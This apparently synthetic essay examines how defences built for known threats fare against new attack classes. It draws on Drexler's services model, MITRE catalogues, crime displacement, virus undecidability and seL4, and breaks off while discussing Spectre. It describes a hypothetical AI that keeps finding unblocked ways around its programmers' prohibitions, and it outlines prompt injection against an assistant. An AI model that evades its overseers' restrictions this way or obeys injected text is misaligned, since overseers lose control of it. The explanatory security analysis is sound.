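# Novel Attack Classes and Defences Built for Known Threats

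## What is a fixed-purpose defence, and when is an attack new in kind?

A fixed-purpose defence is a system whose designers decide before deployment which threats it must deal with, what it can observe, and how it may respond. Examples include a virus scanner that compares files with a database of known malicious programs and a filter that blocks certain kinds of request to a website. Attackers, who do not have to commit in advance, can study the finished defence, look for whatever its designers left out, and then choose a method. This asymmetry has existed in computer security for decades, and versions of it occur in finance, warfare and biosecurity. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because one well-known proposal for living with very capable AI depends on systems with limited jobs, some of them defensive.

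### Bounded services and open-ended agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs some task that people want done. Much earlier writing had pictured it as a single agent with goals of its own. One of the report's main examples is machine translation, where the system receives a text, produces a translation and is then finished. A better translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, all its computation will go into applying that knowledge to the text it is translating.

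An agent with an open-ended goal, by contrast, ranks possible future states of the world and chooses the actions that lead to those it ranks highest. This description doesn't limit which actions it can take. If one action is forbidden, the agent has reason to take the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar option that still serves its goal and isn't covered by the prohibition. A translator has no such reason, because its output isn't judged by any later state of the world.

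Boundedness here means the limits on a system's task, knowledge, observation, time, resources and power to act. Drexler sets tight limits on task and time and almost none on knowledge. He also separates development from use, so that one set of systems builds and upgrades the products while the products stay stable. In his view, perhaps the most important benefit is that developers can test a stable product extensively before they release it. That benefit seems smaller for a defence than for a translator. A large sample of ordinary text is a fair test of a translator because its inputs come mostly from people who want a translation, whereas a defence's inputs come partly from people who are searching for the case its testers missed.

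### Drexler's four steps

Drexler allows that some people may not build well-behaved services, and he expects the same technology to make dangerous agents easier to build. In section 32 of his report, he discusses how a world could coexist with such agents. He argues that if very strong capabilities arrive first as services, people could use them to prepare defences while no hostile agent of comparable strength exists to oppose the work. An agent that appeared later might be enormously capable by present standards, but it would not have a monopoly on capability.

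The preparation has four steps. First, a red team devises attacks and a blue team devises security measures against them in a design competition. The simulations should give the hypothetical attackers an advantage in the quality of their capabilities, while the blue team may give its defences as large an advantage in quantity as it likes. Second, the defenders deploy the measures shown to work, in advance and with more than adequate physical and computing resources. Third, they continuously monitor physical activity, closely enough to put a reliable upper bound on the threatening capabilities of anyone who may be untrustworthy. Fourth, they keep using physical security measures to forestall threats. Drexler notes that crude measures might require strong interventions or stringent limits on people's physical resources, but he presumes that well-designed ones could be milder.

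Drexler's plan is meant to cover more than a fixed list of threats. He wants the recognition of threats to draw on "risk-averse generalizations of worst-case red-team strategies", which means that defenders start from the worst attacks the red team found and treat anything relevantly similar as suspect, erring on the side of caution. He asks for the same kind of generalisation from the blue team's successful measures, and his wider model includes services that develop new services, so the defences can change too. A critic who objects that the plan fails the first time an attacker does something off the list has misread him.

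It is harder to say how far such a generalisation reaches, because tilting a simulation towards the attackers guards against underrating the methods it includes but not against missing the methods it leaves out. Drexler seems aware of this, since he says that thorough exploration would require a good working approximation, at least in designs, to "technological completion". He takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it means roughly the point at which people have attained every important capability that technology could provide. That condition is very demanding, and he offers the whole section only as an abstract sketch.

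### The parts of a specification

A specification states what a defence must detect or prevent, and under which assumptions. Its three parts are threats, observations and responses. In Drexler's plan, the red team supplies the threats, surveillance supplies the observations, and the security measures are the responses. A simpler example is a web server that holds a folder of public files and, elsewhere on the same disk, files that outsiders must not read. A common flaw called path traversal lets an outsider supply a file name that leads out of the public folder and into the rest of the disk. A specification against it includes the threat (a request for a file outside the folder), an observation (the location the requested name actually leads to) and a response (refusing the request).

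Each part can fail on its own. The designers may never have thought of the threat. They may have listed it but put no sensor where it could be detected. Or the sensor may work but the system may have no acceptable response, for instance because the only measure that would stop the attack would also block customers.

Designers can start the list of threats from two public catalogues maintained by the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw that occur in software and hardware, such as path traversal. *CWE List Version 4.20* has 944 weaknesses. The other catalogue, ATT&CK, covers what intruders do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) describes its design and defines its terms. A tactic is the intruder's aim at a given moment, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way of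 achieving that aim, a sub-technique is a more specific way, and a procedure is the exact form in which a real group has carried it out.

An entry for a technique closely follows the three-part pattern. It describes the behaviour, lists the data sources in which the behaviour may show, and gives advice on detection and prevention or notes that there may be none. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for the part of the catalogue that covers company networks. MITRE had meanwhile extended the catalogue from Windows to Mac, Linux and cloud systems and reorganised it to make room for sub-techniques, so the growth does not measure how many new techniques attackers invented. The October release also has 703 detection strategies, close to one for each technique or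 sub-technique, but only 44 mitigations. This most likely means that one preventive measure often works against many techniques, while analysts have to work out detection nearly case by case.

Strom and colleagues acknowledge that their list draws largely on publicly reported incidents, and that most incidents never become public. They consider it unrealistic to cover every technique, or every procedure within a technique, since defenders often cannot know all the procedures in advance. MITRE updates the list twice a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a technique can be in use for months before it has an entry.

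A defender may be able to do little about a threat even when it is already catalogued. Strom and colleagues give the example of a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network they have entered, but administrators also run it for innocent reasons, often enough that an alarm on each use would be excessive. Intruders can also get the same details from another tool. Although the command's use is easy to observe, the most sensible response may be to keep a record in case somebody needs it later.

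### A ladder of novelty

How much an unlisted attack matters depends on how far it departs from the listed ones. The smallest departure is a change of victim, as when an attacker uses a published exploit for a path-traversal flaw on a web server that nobody has attacked before. Signature detection, which matches activity against descriptions of known attacks, will catch the attempt if the operator has installed the right description.

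A variant exploits the same flaw with a request that looks different. Computers often accept several spellings of one file name, and MITRE's *CWE Glossary* lists failure to recognise such equivalents as a frequent factor in vulnerabilities. A signature that matches only one spelling misses the others. The remedy is canonicalisation, in which the server converts every name to a single standard form before checking where it leads. The designers identified the threat correctly and need only improve how the defence observes requests.

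A new technique in a known attack class is a step further up in novelty. An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same kind of broken assumption, and an attack technique is a particular way of exploiting it. Path traversal breaks the assumption that a file name from an outsider leads somewhere inside the permitted folder. Suppose the site begins to accept compressed archives and unpacks them automatically, and an attacker puts a file name that leads outside the folder inside an archive. The request looks normal, so a filter that inspects only requested names doesn't flag it. A designer who understood the class and made the server check every file name from an outsider at the moment of use would have covered archives without having thought of them.

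A new class of attack breaks a different assumption, so handling file names more carefully does not help against it. Suppose the owner adds a customer-service assistant built on a large language model. Developers of such assistants often put their own instructions and text from strangers in a single prompt and rely on the model to keep the two apart. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current language models enforce no security boundary between them. A stranger's message can therefore act as an instruction, and the assistant may disclose a private file that it had permission to open. This attack, called prompt injection, was named only in 2022.

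At the top of the ladder, the harm itself is new. If the server's defence exists only to keep private files private, an attacker can encrypt the disk and demand a ransom, or flood the site until it stops answering, and the defence will still have met its specification because no secret has leaked. ATT&CK had a gap of this sort. According to Strom and colleagues, its tactics had historically concerned the theft of information, and MITRE added a tactic called Impact in 2019 to cover attacks that destroy, disrupt or falsify. People had been flooding websites for many years by then, but the harm was new to the catalogue, and a defence built from the earlier version would have been as unprepared for it as for a newly invented attack.

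### How the level of description changes the answer

Whether an attack belongs to a new class also depends on how broadly the classes are defined. In SQL injection, a much older attack than prompt injection, text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a command in the site's database. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C traces SQL injection and several other serious vulnerabilities to the recurring mistake of mishandling data and instructions. By that broad description, prompt injection belongs to an old class. But he advises security staff not to treat it like SQL injection. Established programming practice prevents a large share of SQL injection, whereas prompt injection may never be fully preventable as a category. A narrower description that separates the two attacks is more useful to anyone building a defence, and by that description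 prompt injection is new.

MITRE's curators decide such cases largely by what is useful to defenders. Before they create an entry, Strom and colleagues ask whether the behaviour needs different detection or mitigation, and whether defenders would think of it separately. SQL injection failed that test, so they filed it as a detail under a broader technique, the exploitation of public-facing applications, and left the specifics to catalogues such as CWE. Categories can also change when the attacks have not. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record the split of the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Anyone counting new categories that month would have mistaken this reclassification for a new kind of attack.

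A designer can choose a description broad enough to cover almost every intrusion, past or future, such as "unauthorised access", but it may be too general to show how to detect or prevent them. MITRE warns against using *CWE-284* (Improper Access Control), which is nearly that broad, to classify real vulnerabilities. It gives the same warning for *CWE-285* (Improper Authorization), which is one grade less abstract. The four CWE grades, from broadest to narrowest, are pillar, class, base and variant. ("Class" here is a grade of abstraction and has nothing to do with broken assumptions.) Path traversal is a base weakness, and the CWE glossary says that entries at this grade have "sufficient details to infer specific methods for detection and prevention". Variants are tied to a certain type of product, typically one language or technology.

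"Unauthorised access" is hard to detect because it depends on permission, which a detector cannot observe in the traffic. When a thief logs in with a stolen password, the request may match the owner's byte for byte. Strom and colleagues make a similar point about their technique Valid Accounts, where the use of an account would rarely justify an alarm without further context. By contrast, a machine can search quickly for a byte pattern, meaning a fixed string of data taken from one known attack, without judging permission or intent. However, the pattern covers that attack and little else.

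A defence can sometimes cover a broad class of attacks and still detect them reliably. The check on where a file name leads covers every spelling of the name and a good many techniques that nobody listed, and a computer can decide each case. This is possible because the designers put the check inside the server, at the moment it opens a file, which requires access that an outside filter lacks. Drexler's surveillance takes a similar approach on a far larger scale. It watches physical capability, which is broader than any list of weapons, and he assumes that defenders can put an upper bound on it. A server's designer can say exactly what must not happen and where to look for it, but a bound on physical capability is only as good as the defenders' knowledge of what a given stock of materials and machines could do. An attack of a new kind may be the first evidence that they misjudged this.

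## Why does blocking known routes lead attackers to unlisted ones?

Defenders usually start by blocking the attacks they know about. An attacker who still wants the same result then looks for another way to get it, so how much the defenders gain depends on how well that other way works. The best-known version of this argument comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It was originally about an AI system whose programmers keep forbidding things it tries to do.

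### The argument about patches

The Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that to its goal. It then plans to use cocaine instead. When they penalise every legally scheduled drug, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalise the AI for forcibly drugging anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin to willing customers. After some of these patches, the AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find new options.

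The AI keeps moving to the nearest unblocked strategy because a strategy very similar to the one that scores best by the AI's own criterion probably scores nearly as well.

Arbital expects the pattern to recur when three conditions hold. First, the system chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever made a blocked option attractive can also lead to a similar one. Second, the domain is too rich for the designers to check all the similar options. In noughts and crosses they could forbid the centre square, inspect the other eight, and confirm that none plays the same role, but nobody can do this for ways of making people happy. Third, nobody has given the system an exact test of what is wanted and what is not. Chess is also too complicated for people to list the good moves, but a chess program can recognise checkmate exactly, so its programmers do not have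 to keep patching its definition of good play.

### When the searcher is an outsider

The programmers in Arbital's scenario can rewrite the AI's goal, at least in the early rounds, and they see each plan before the AI acts on it. A defender facing an outside attacker can do neither. The defender can only make some actions impossible, riskier or more expensive, and often learns of a new plan when the attack happens.

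The organisers of a wargame tournament were in this position with Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat. Before 1982, Eurisko designed fleets for the tournament, whose rules required each side to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Its designs used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers could not edit the program, so they changed the rules to slow the swap down. Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

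Arbital's conditions apply somewhat differently to outsiders. Any competent attacker chooses actions for their consequences. Similarity matters less than in the happiness example, because an attacker will take the best remaining option even if it looks nothing like the old one. It still matters if the attacker's skills and tools suit only certain methods. The condition about exact tests sometimes fails because the defender has one, such as the web server's check on where a file name leads. But a precise definition of the harm is little help to a defender who can act only on the routes to it. An airport authority knows exactly what a hijacking is, but it still has to decide at the gate who may board, largely by what they are carrying.

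Finally, an outside attacker, such as a thief, may give up because stealing is no longer worth the trouble, whereas the imagined AI has one goal and nothing else to do. Much of the evidence on human attackers depends on their being able to give up.

### A model of blocked routes

Let A be the set of actions open to the attacker, u(a) the payoff to the attacker of action a, and B the set of actions the defender has blocked. The attacker takes the best action in A that is not in B. The value of blocking is the drop in the attacker's best payoff:

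V(B) = max u(a) over all of A − max u(a) over A without B

The number of blocked actions doesn't appear in this formula, so a defender could block thousands of attacks and gain almost nothing if one equally good route stays open.

Suppose there are n routes, with payoffs that are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the defender blocks the best k. The n payoffs divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. On average, the best route therefore lies one gap below 1, and each blocked route moves the attacker down one more gap. The expected best remaining payoff is (n − k)/(n + 1), so blocking reduces the attacker's expected payoff by k/(n + 1), which is roughly the share of routes blocked.

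| Number of routes | Expected best payoff, nothing blocked | Best 50 blocked | 50 blocked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Blocking the best 50 routes removes about a twentieth of the attacker's payoff when there are 1,000 routes, and most of it when there are 60. The last column shows the payoff when the defender cannot tell which routes are best and blocks 50 at random. Even with 60 routes, the attacker keeps a payoff of 0.91, so a long list of blocked attacks gives little protection if it omits the ones that matter most.

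The attacker doesn't need to find the single best of the 950 remaining routes. Someone who tries 20 of them at random and keeps the best will reach about 0.90 on average, compared with about 0.95 for 20 tries if the defender had blocked nothing. When good routes are plentiful, limits on the attacker's search protect the defender much less than one might expect.

The set A can also grow, as it does in Arbital's example each time the AI becomes more capable. If the attacker in the 60-route case discovers 40 new routes of the same kind, the expected best payoff rises from 0.16 to about 0.98. The defender's 50 blocks all still work, but they no longer reduce that payoff by much.

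The model's least realistic assumption is that the payoffs of different attacks are independent. Similar attacks tend to have similar payoffs, which helps an attacker who starts looking close to the blocked route and a defender who can block a whole group of similar attacks at once, as the server's check does. The model also leaves out methods that work better together, where blocking one makes the other less useful.

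### Three ways out, and whether they work on attackers

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a system could learn the pattern behind its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, but it then breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. A better robot would infer from what these patches have in common that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hopes that with enough varied patches, a system could infer prohibitions quite unlike any it had received, but he leaves open whether this is possible and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

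"Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated shape. Arbital argues that labelled examples chosen by people would probably miss some dimensions of a set like this, and that a more capable system would find them. This seems right for cases very different from the examples, but too pessimistic for similar ones, since a robot that has seen broken vases in five colours should recognise one in a sixth.

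Armstrong's idea doesn't apply to an outside attacker, who has no interest in learning what the defender meant. But the defender can use it by training a detector on past attacks and hoping it will recognise related ones. Drexler similarly wants defenders to generalise from the red team's worst attacks. In the model, successful generalisation raises k without anyone having to list the extra routes. It should help most against variants and new techniques in a known class, and least against attacks that break a different assumption.

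Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital article that he agreed with its basic view but drew a different lesson. He thought a system that maximises X minus some improvised penalties looked "totally doomed", so sensible developers would build something else. To him the argument counts against one way of designing AI, and researchers who say the problem won't arise may only mean that nobody will build such a system. His critic replied on the page that they disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. Christiano favoured designs that act on what their overseers would approve of, but his critic expected those designs to end up maximising too.

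Christiano's answer is reasonable for people who choose what to build, but it doesn't help defenders, who don't design their attackers and have to assume that some attackers will look for the best option available.

Arbital's remedy is an allowlist, which permits only listed actions. The AI would work within conservative categories of approved strategies, whereas the usual approach allows any strategy that isn't forbidden. In the model, the attacker's payoff then depends on the most harmful action on the list, and newly discovered routes don't matter unless the list already permits them. This is a large improvement, although a permitted action can still serve an attack. An allowlist also requires control over everything the attacker might do, so an airline can use one for what passengers bring into the cabin, but a government can't restrict a kidnapper to a list of permitted actions.

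### Metal detectors and hostage-taking

Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) compares transnational aircraft hijackings with other hostage-taking from 1968 to 1990. In the three years after the detectors were installed, hijackings fell steeply and other hostage-taking rose greatly. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler find the switch plausible because both kinds of attack can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity.

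*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tracked several kinds of attack together, using quarterly data for 1968 to 1988, and estimated how each changed after a policy was introduced. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and also incidents involving diplomats, which shows that a block can sometimes reduce attacks it does not target. But kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, sieges decreased and, in the long run, assassinations increased.

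An evaluation that counted only hijackings would have missed the increases in other kinds of attack. The economist William Landes reported in 1978 that hijackings had become far rarer after airports introduced metal detectors. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders later found a one-for-one shift to other logistically complex attacks, such as kidnappings.

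Lum, Kennedy and Sherley's meta-analysis of five studies, summarised on the US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions website, found a similar result. Greater airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. The lack of significance doesn't prove that the total stayed the same, and adding hijackings to bombings and assassinations treats very different harms as equal. Four of the five studies also relied on data from 1968 to 1988, so they are far from independent. A review summary from Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. Substitution after 1973 still seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

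Total harm may even have risen, because Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. V(B) measures the attacker's loss, and the defender's gain can be smaller or even negative.

The detectors also lost some of their effect on hijacking itself. Between 1978 and 1981, hijackers found ways around them, including plastic guns and bottles of liquid that they claimed was flammable. The detectors still found metal, but A had grown because hijackers had discovered how to threaten passengers without it.

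### Why crime often doesn't move

Research on ordinary crime, however, suggests that blocking some opportunities does not usually lead offenders to others. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They concluded that displacement, the movement of crime to other places, times, targets or methods, was the exception. When it did occur, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime.

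The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down into 572 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and 27% showed the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell where the measure did not apply. For example, after banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell and there was no sign that offenders had moved to other kinds of robbery. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places and found no substantial displacement to nearby areas.

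These findings seriously challenge the view that blocking a route merely moves the attack, but they are weaker evidence about unlisted methods. Nearly half of the 572 checks looked for movement to another place. Only 49 looked for a change in tactics, and 11 of those found one. Offenders who moved to another jurisdiction, or to crimes that victims rarely report, could also go unnoticed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* adds that reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, and that many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to establish whether it had occurred.

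Crime can fall even when offenders change their methods. Bowers and other colleagues studied a scheme that restricted access to the backs of houses. Burglars eventually made more use of front doors and other entry points, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

### What separates the cases

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with other places and methods, and what other opportunities exist. All three fit the model once it includes the effort of searching and the option of giving up.

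If the best 50 of 1,000 routes are blocked, the remaining payoffs lie between 0 and about 0.95. The attacker should keep trying routes until another try would gain less, on average, than it costs. If c is the cost of a try and r is the payoff at which the attacker should stop, then (0.95 − r)²/(2 × 0.95) = c, and r is also the expected value of the whole search after costs. The search is worth about 0.81 at c = 0.01 and about 0.51 at c = 0.1. An attacker who could get 0.6 from something else, such as legal work, will therefore search in the first case but not in the second, although the same 950 routes are open in both.

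The casual shoplifter is close to the second case. Stealing is easy in a familiar shop, but once that shop improves its security, the next easy target may be far away, with unfamiliar staff and exits. The shoplifter does not want the item much and can pay for it or go without. The hostage-takers of the 1970s had more demanding aims and several methods that served them almost equally well, and they were organised enough to learn a new one. Smuggling is a similar case within ordinary crime. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review from a British centre for security research, describes how employees at the port of Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. Some bypassed checks for the traffickers or supplied access cards.

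Even for highly motivated attackers, some methods are not substitutes for each other. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) found little evidence that armed groups were strictly replacing conventional civil war with terrorism. More often, the groups used terrorism within civil wars, where terrorism and conventional fighting could make each other more effective, so blocking one may weaken both.

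Displacement can also emerge gradually. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understanding Your Local Displacement Potential* advises police to allow for this and to ask whether offenders are able and likely to learn new skills. Hijackers got round metal detectors about five years after the detectors arrived, so an evaluation that ended in 1976 would have shown the block on hijacking intact. In computer security, much of this learning can be quick and take little effort. An attacker can run thousands of automated tries against a copy of the defence, and once one person has found a working method, others can use it without repeating the search.

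## Can any specification of attacks be complete?

A defender might try to define attacks by the harm they do and build a machine that recognises all of them, rather than block routes one at a time. For computer programs, there are theorems about how far this can work. The best-known theorem is negative, but it rules out less than its wording suggests.

### A program that contradicts its detector

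In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He then proved that no detector can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it is a virus.

Suppose there were such a detector, D. It accepts the text of any program, always finishes, and outputs "virus" exactly when the program is one. Someone writes a program C that contains a copy of D. When C runs, it first runs D on C's own text. If D outputs "virus", C stops without doing anything. If D outputs "not a virus", C infects another program.

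Either answer is wrong, because C infects nothing if D labels it a virus and infects something if D labels it clean. D could avoid both errors by never finishing, but then it would be useless as a detector. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it also applies to any improved version. The improved detector may classify C correctly, but it will fail on a new program that contains the improved detector in place of D.

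*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every program. Given any program P, one can redirect everything it writes to a throwaway copy of the files, so that it can't infect anything, and add an instruction to infect another program once P has finished. The combined program is a virus if and only if P stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

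The same construction works if the final instruction leaks a password or deletes a disk. H. G. Rice proved the general result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The theorem concerns what programs do rather than their text, so a scanner can always check whether a file contains a certain byte pattern. For programs, the conflict between broad descriptions and reliable detection is partly mathematical, and better engineering can't remove it entirely. The theorem doesn't affect the web server's check on file names, which examines one name at a time and never has to predict what a program will do.

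### One virus that defeats every detector

Cohen's theorem leaves open whether defenders could write an exact detector for each virus once they had a sample. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that for some viruses they can't. Their virus contains a replaceable part that determines whether a copy spreads, and each time it spreads, it fills that part of the new copy with a random program. For any detector, one possible copy contains that detector and runs it on itself. If the detector flags the copy, the copy doesn't spread, so it isn't an instance of the virus and the detector is wrong. If the detector doesn't flag the copy, it spreads, and the detector has missed an instance of the virus.

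Cohen showed that every detector misjudges some virus, though it could be a different one for each detector. Chess and White showed that a single virus can defeat every detector, even if the defenders have analysed it completely. A detector can still catch every copy if it is allowed some false alarms.

Chess and White thought the immediate practical impact was small. No user would complain about an alarm on a program that consults the scanner and then stops. Real scanners rely on approximations, such as looking for a particular string of data in a particular place, and would give false alarms on an enormous number of possible programs that nobody will ever have on a computer. Users want a scanner that catches working copies of a virus and rarely flags programs that people have.

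The theorems guarantee at least one mistake, but they don't establish how many there will be or whether any will matter. A scanner that flags every program containing a copy of the scanner is wrong about some of those programs, but these errors do almost no harm. Undecidability is therefore a poor explanation of why real scanners miss attacks. Attackers look for ordinary gaps, and would probably find some even if Rice's theorem were false.

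The theorems also assume unlimited memory. Evans notes that on a real computer, one could in principle settle the halting problem by running the program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But the number of possible states of even 16 kilobytes of memory has more than 39,000 digits, so this is impractical.

### Three escapes and their costs

A defender can avoid the theorems by not requiring a detector to be right about every program. One way is to allow only one kind of error. Evans points out that a detector that always answers "virus" never misses one, and a detector that never answers "virus" gives no false alarms. Less extreme versions can be useful. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a check meant to admit only programs that eventually stop. If it admits only those that stop within 100 steps, it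 rejects every program that runs forever, but also every good program that needs more than 100 steps.

Cohen expected this caution to become more restrictive over time. A system that can't trace exactly where information has been must treat some clean files as contaminated, so users lose access to them and the system moves towards complete isolation. He also considered raising an alarm only when activity passed some threshold of rarity, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. The theorems don't address how often false alarms would inconvenience users in practice.

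A second way around the problem is to restrict the programs that people can run. Cohen argued that a virus spreads freely when users share information, recipients can pass it on, and a computer can treat any information as a program. A system that only displays files can't be infected, because it can't change anything. Cohen thought this might suit a fixed database or a mail system, but not a place where people develop software. Isolating users from one another also works, although they lose the benefit of other people's programs. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only policy then known to be provably safe.

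The third escape is an allowlist, which permits only approved programs. Checking whether a program is identical to an approved copy requires no prediction of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. One drawback is that harmless new programs have to wait for approval. Another, less obvious, is that some approved programs can run other programs. A Basic interpreter, for example, reads a file and carries out the instructions in it. Cohen observed that such an interpreter can run a virus written in Basic even if the interpreter itself never changes. An administrator who approves the interpreter has in effect approved every possible Basic program, unless the list also covers the files the interpreter may read. The same is true of an office application that runs macros, the small programs stored inside documents.

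Someone also has to decide which programs go on the allowlist. Cohen describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) that someone had altered to add a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The compiler also added this alteration to new versions of itself, so an administrator who approved the next version after reading its clean source code would have let the attack through. Still, drawing up an allowlist is easier than universal detection, because there are fewer programs to judge and the person judging them can reject any program when the evidence is unclear.

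### Policies that a monitor can enforce

A defender can let a program run and stop it just before it does something forbidden, instead of judging it beforehand. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies this method can enforce. His monitor has access only to the steps a program has taken so far in a single run, not to its future steps or to what it would have done in other circumstances. Firewalls work this way, as do most of the protections built into operating systems.

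Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold. Whether a run complies with the policy must depend on that run alone. No later step can undo a violation, because the program might end before reaching that step. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and roughly, they require that some bad thing never happens.

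One enforceable policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read, and afterwards stops the program if it tries to send. This works even on a program that nobody has analysed. Hamlen and colleagues make the same point about a rule against writing to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No advance check can determine for every program whether it will ever do this, but a monitor can stop a program that is about to. The web server's file check uses the same method, and the method can also preserve invariants in running systems.

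Information-flow policies differ in that they limit what an outsider can work out about a secret by watching the system. Suppose a program holds a secret, either 0 or 1, and prints 0. The outsider learns nothing if the program would have printed 0 in either case, but learns the secret if the program prints whatever the secret is. The two versions of the program behave differently only when the secret is 1, so a monitor that watches one run in which the secret is 0 can't tell them apart.

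A monitor can still prevent some leaks by enforcing a stricter policy. The ban on sending after reading stops a program from sending out the contents of a file, but it also stops harmless messages. Sometimes changing the program works better. Hamlen and colleagues describe a secret file whose existence must stay hidden from untrusted programs. No monitor can enforce exactly that policy, but a tool can, by rewriting each program so that directory listings leave out the file. The tool never has to decide whether the program would have reacted to the file.

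Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's result. They showed that no real monitor can enforce some of the policies that meet his conditions, even with the added requirement that a computer can check each finite run. Schneider had already given a practical example, a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a certain number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this rule because time keeps passing even after it stops the program.

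For an open-ended set of attacks, the more serious difficulty is defining "send". Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the designer must include them all in the definition. The monitor covers every program, but only the listed kinds of sending. A program that can't send an ordinary message may still be able to communicate by slowing the computer down in a pattern that another program can time.

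### What the seL4 proofs cover

A formal proof covers more than any list of attacks can, because it applies to everything that could happen within its mathematical model. Such proofs are possible despite Rice's theorem, which rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. A proof can cover just one program, which developers can write to be easy to reason about.

The best-known example is seL4, which Drexler cites in his report. It is a microkernel, a small version of the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind it. In 2009, its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the C code meets an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. The paper *seL4* assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the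 kernel and a small amount of low-level assembly code are correct.

They later extended the proofs to the binary code that the processor runs, which removed the need to trust the compiler on supported processors. They also proved integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it can't learn information without permission. A monitor watching a single run can't enforce confidentiality because it concerns information flow, but a proof can establish it by reasoning about all possible runs together. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the proofs had grown to more than a million lines across several types of processor.

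These proofs cover every request that is possible in the model, so an attacker can't get round them by sending the kernel a request that its designers never thought of. This is much stronger than testing, which covers only the requests somebody tried.

But the result depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The proof for the Arm version assumes that about 340 lines of assembly are correct, along with about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. Devices such as network cards can often read and write memory directly, so the proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can pass. The developers say this last assumption is false, because the model leaves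 out timing.

### Spectre and the timing gap

They had known about this gap for years. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre then responsible for the work, stated in its slides on the information-flow theorem that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". Researchers had already described attacks that recover secrets by measuring how long a computation takes.

In 2018, researchers published Spectre, a group of attacks on a feature of most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the abandoned work may already have changed the contents of the caches, the small, fast memories close to the processor. Another program can time its own memory accesses to detect the change and infer something about data it has no permission to read.

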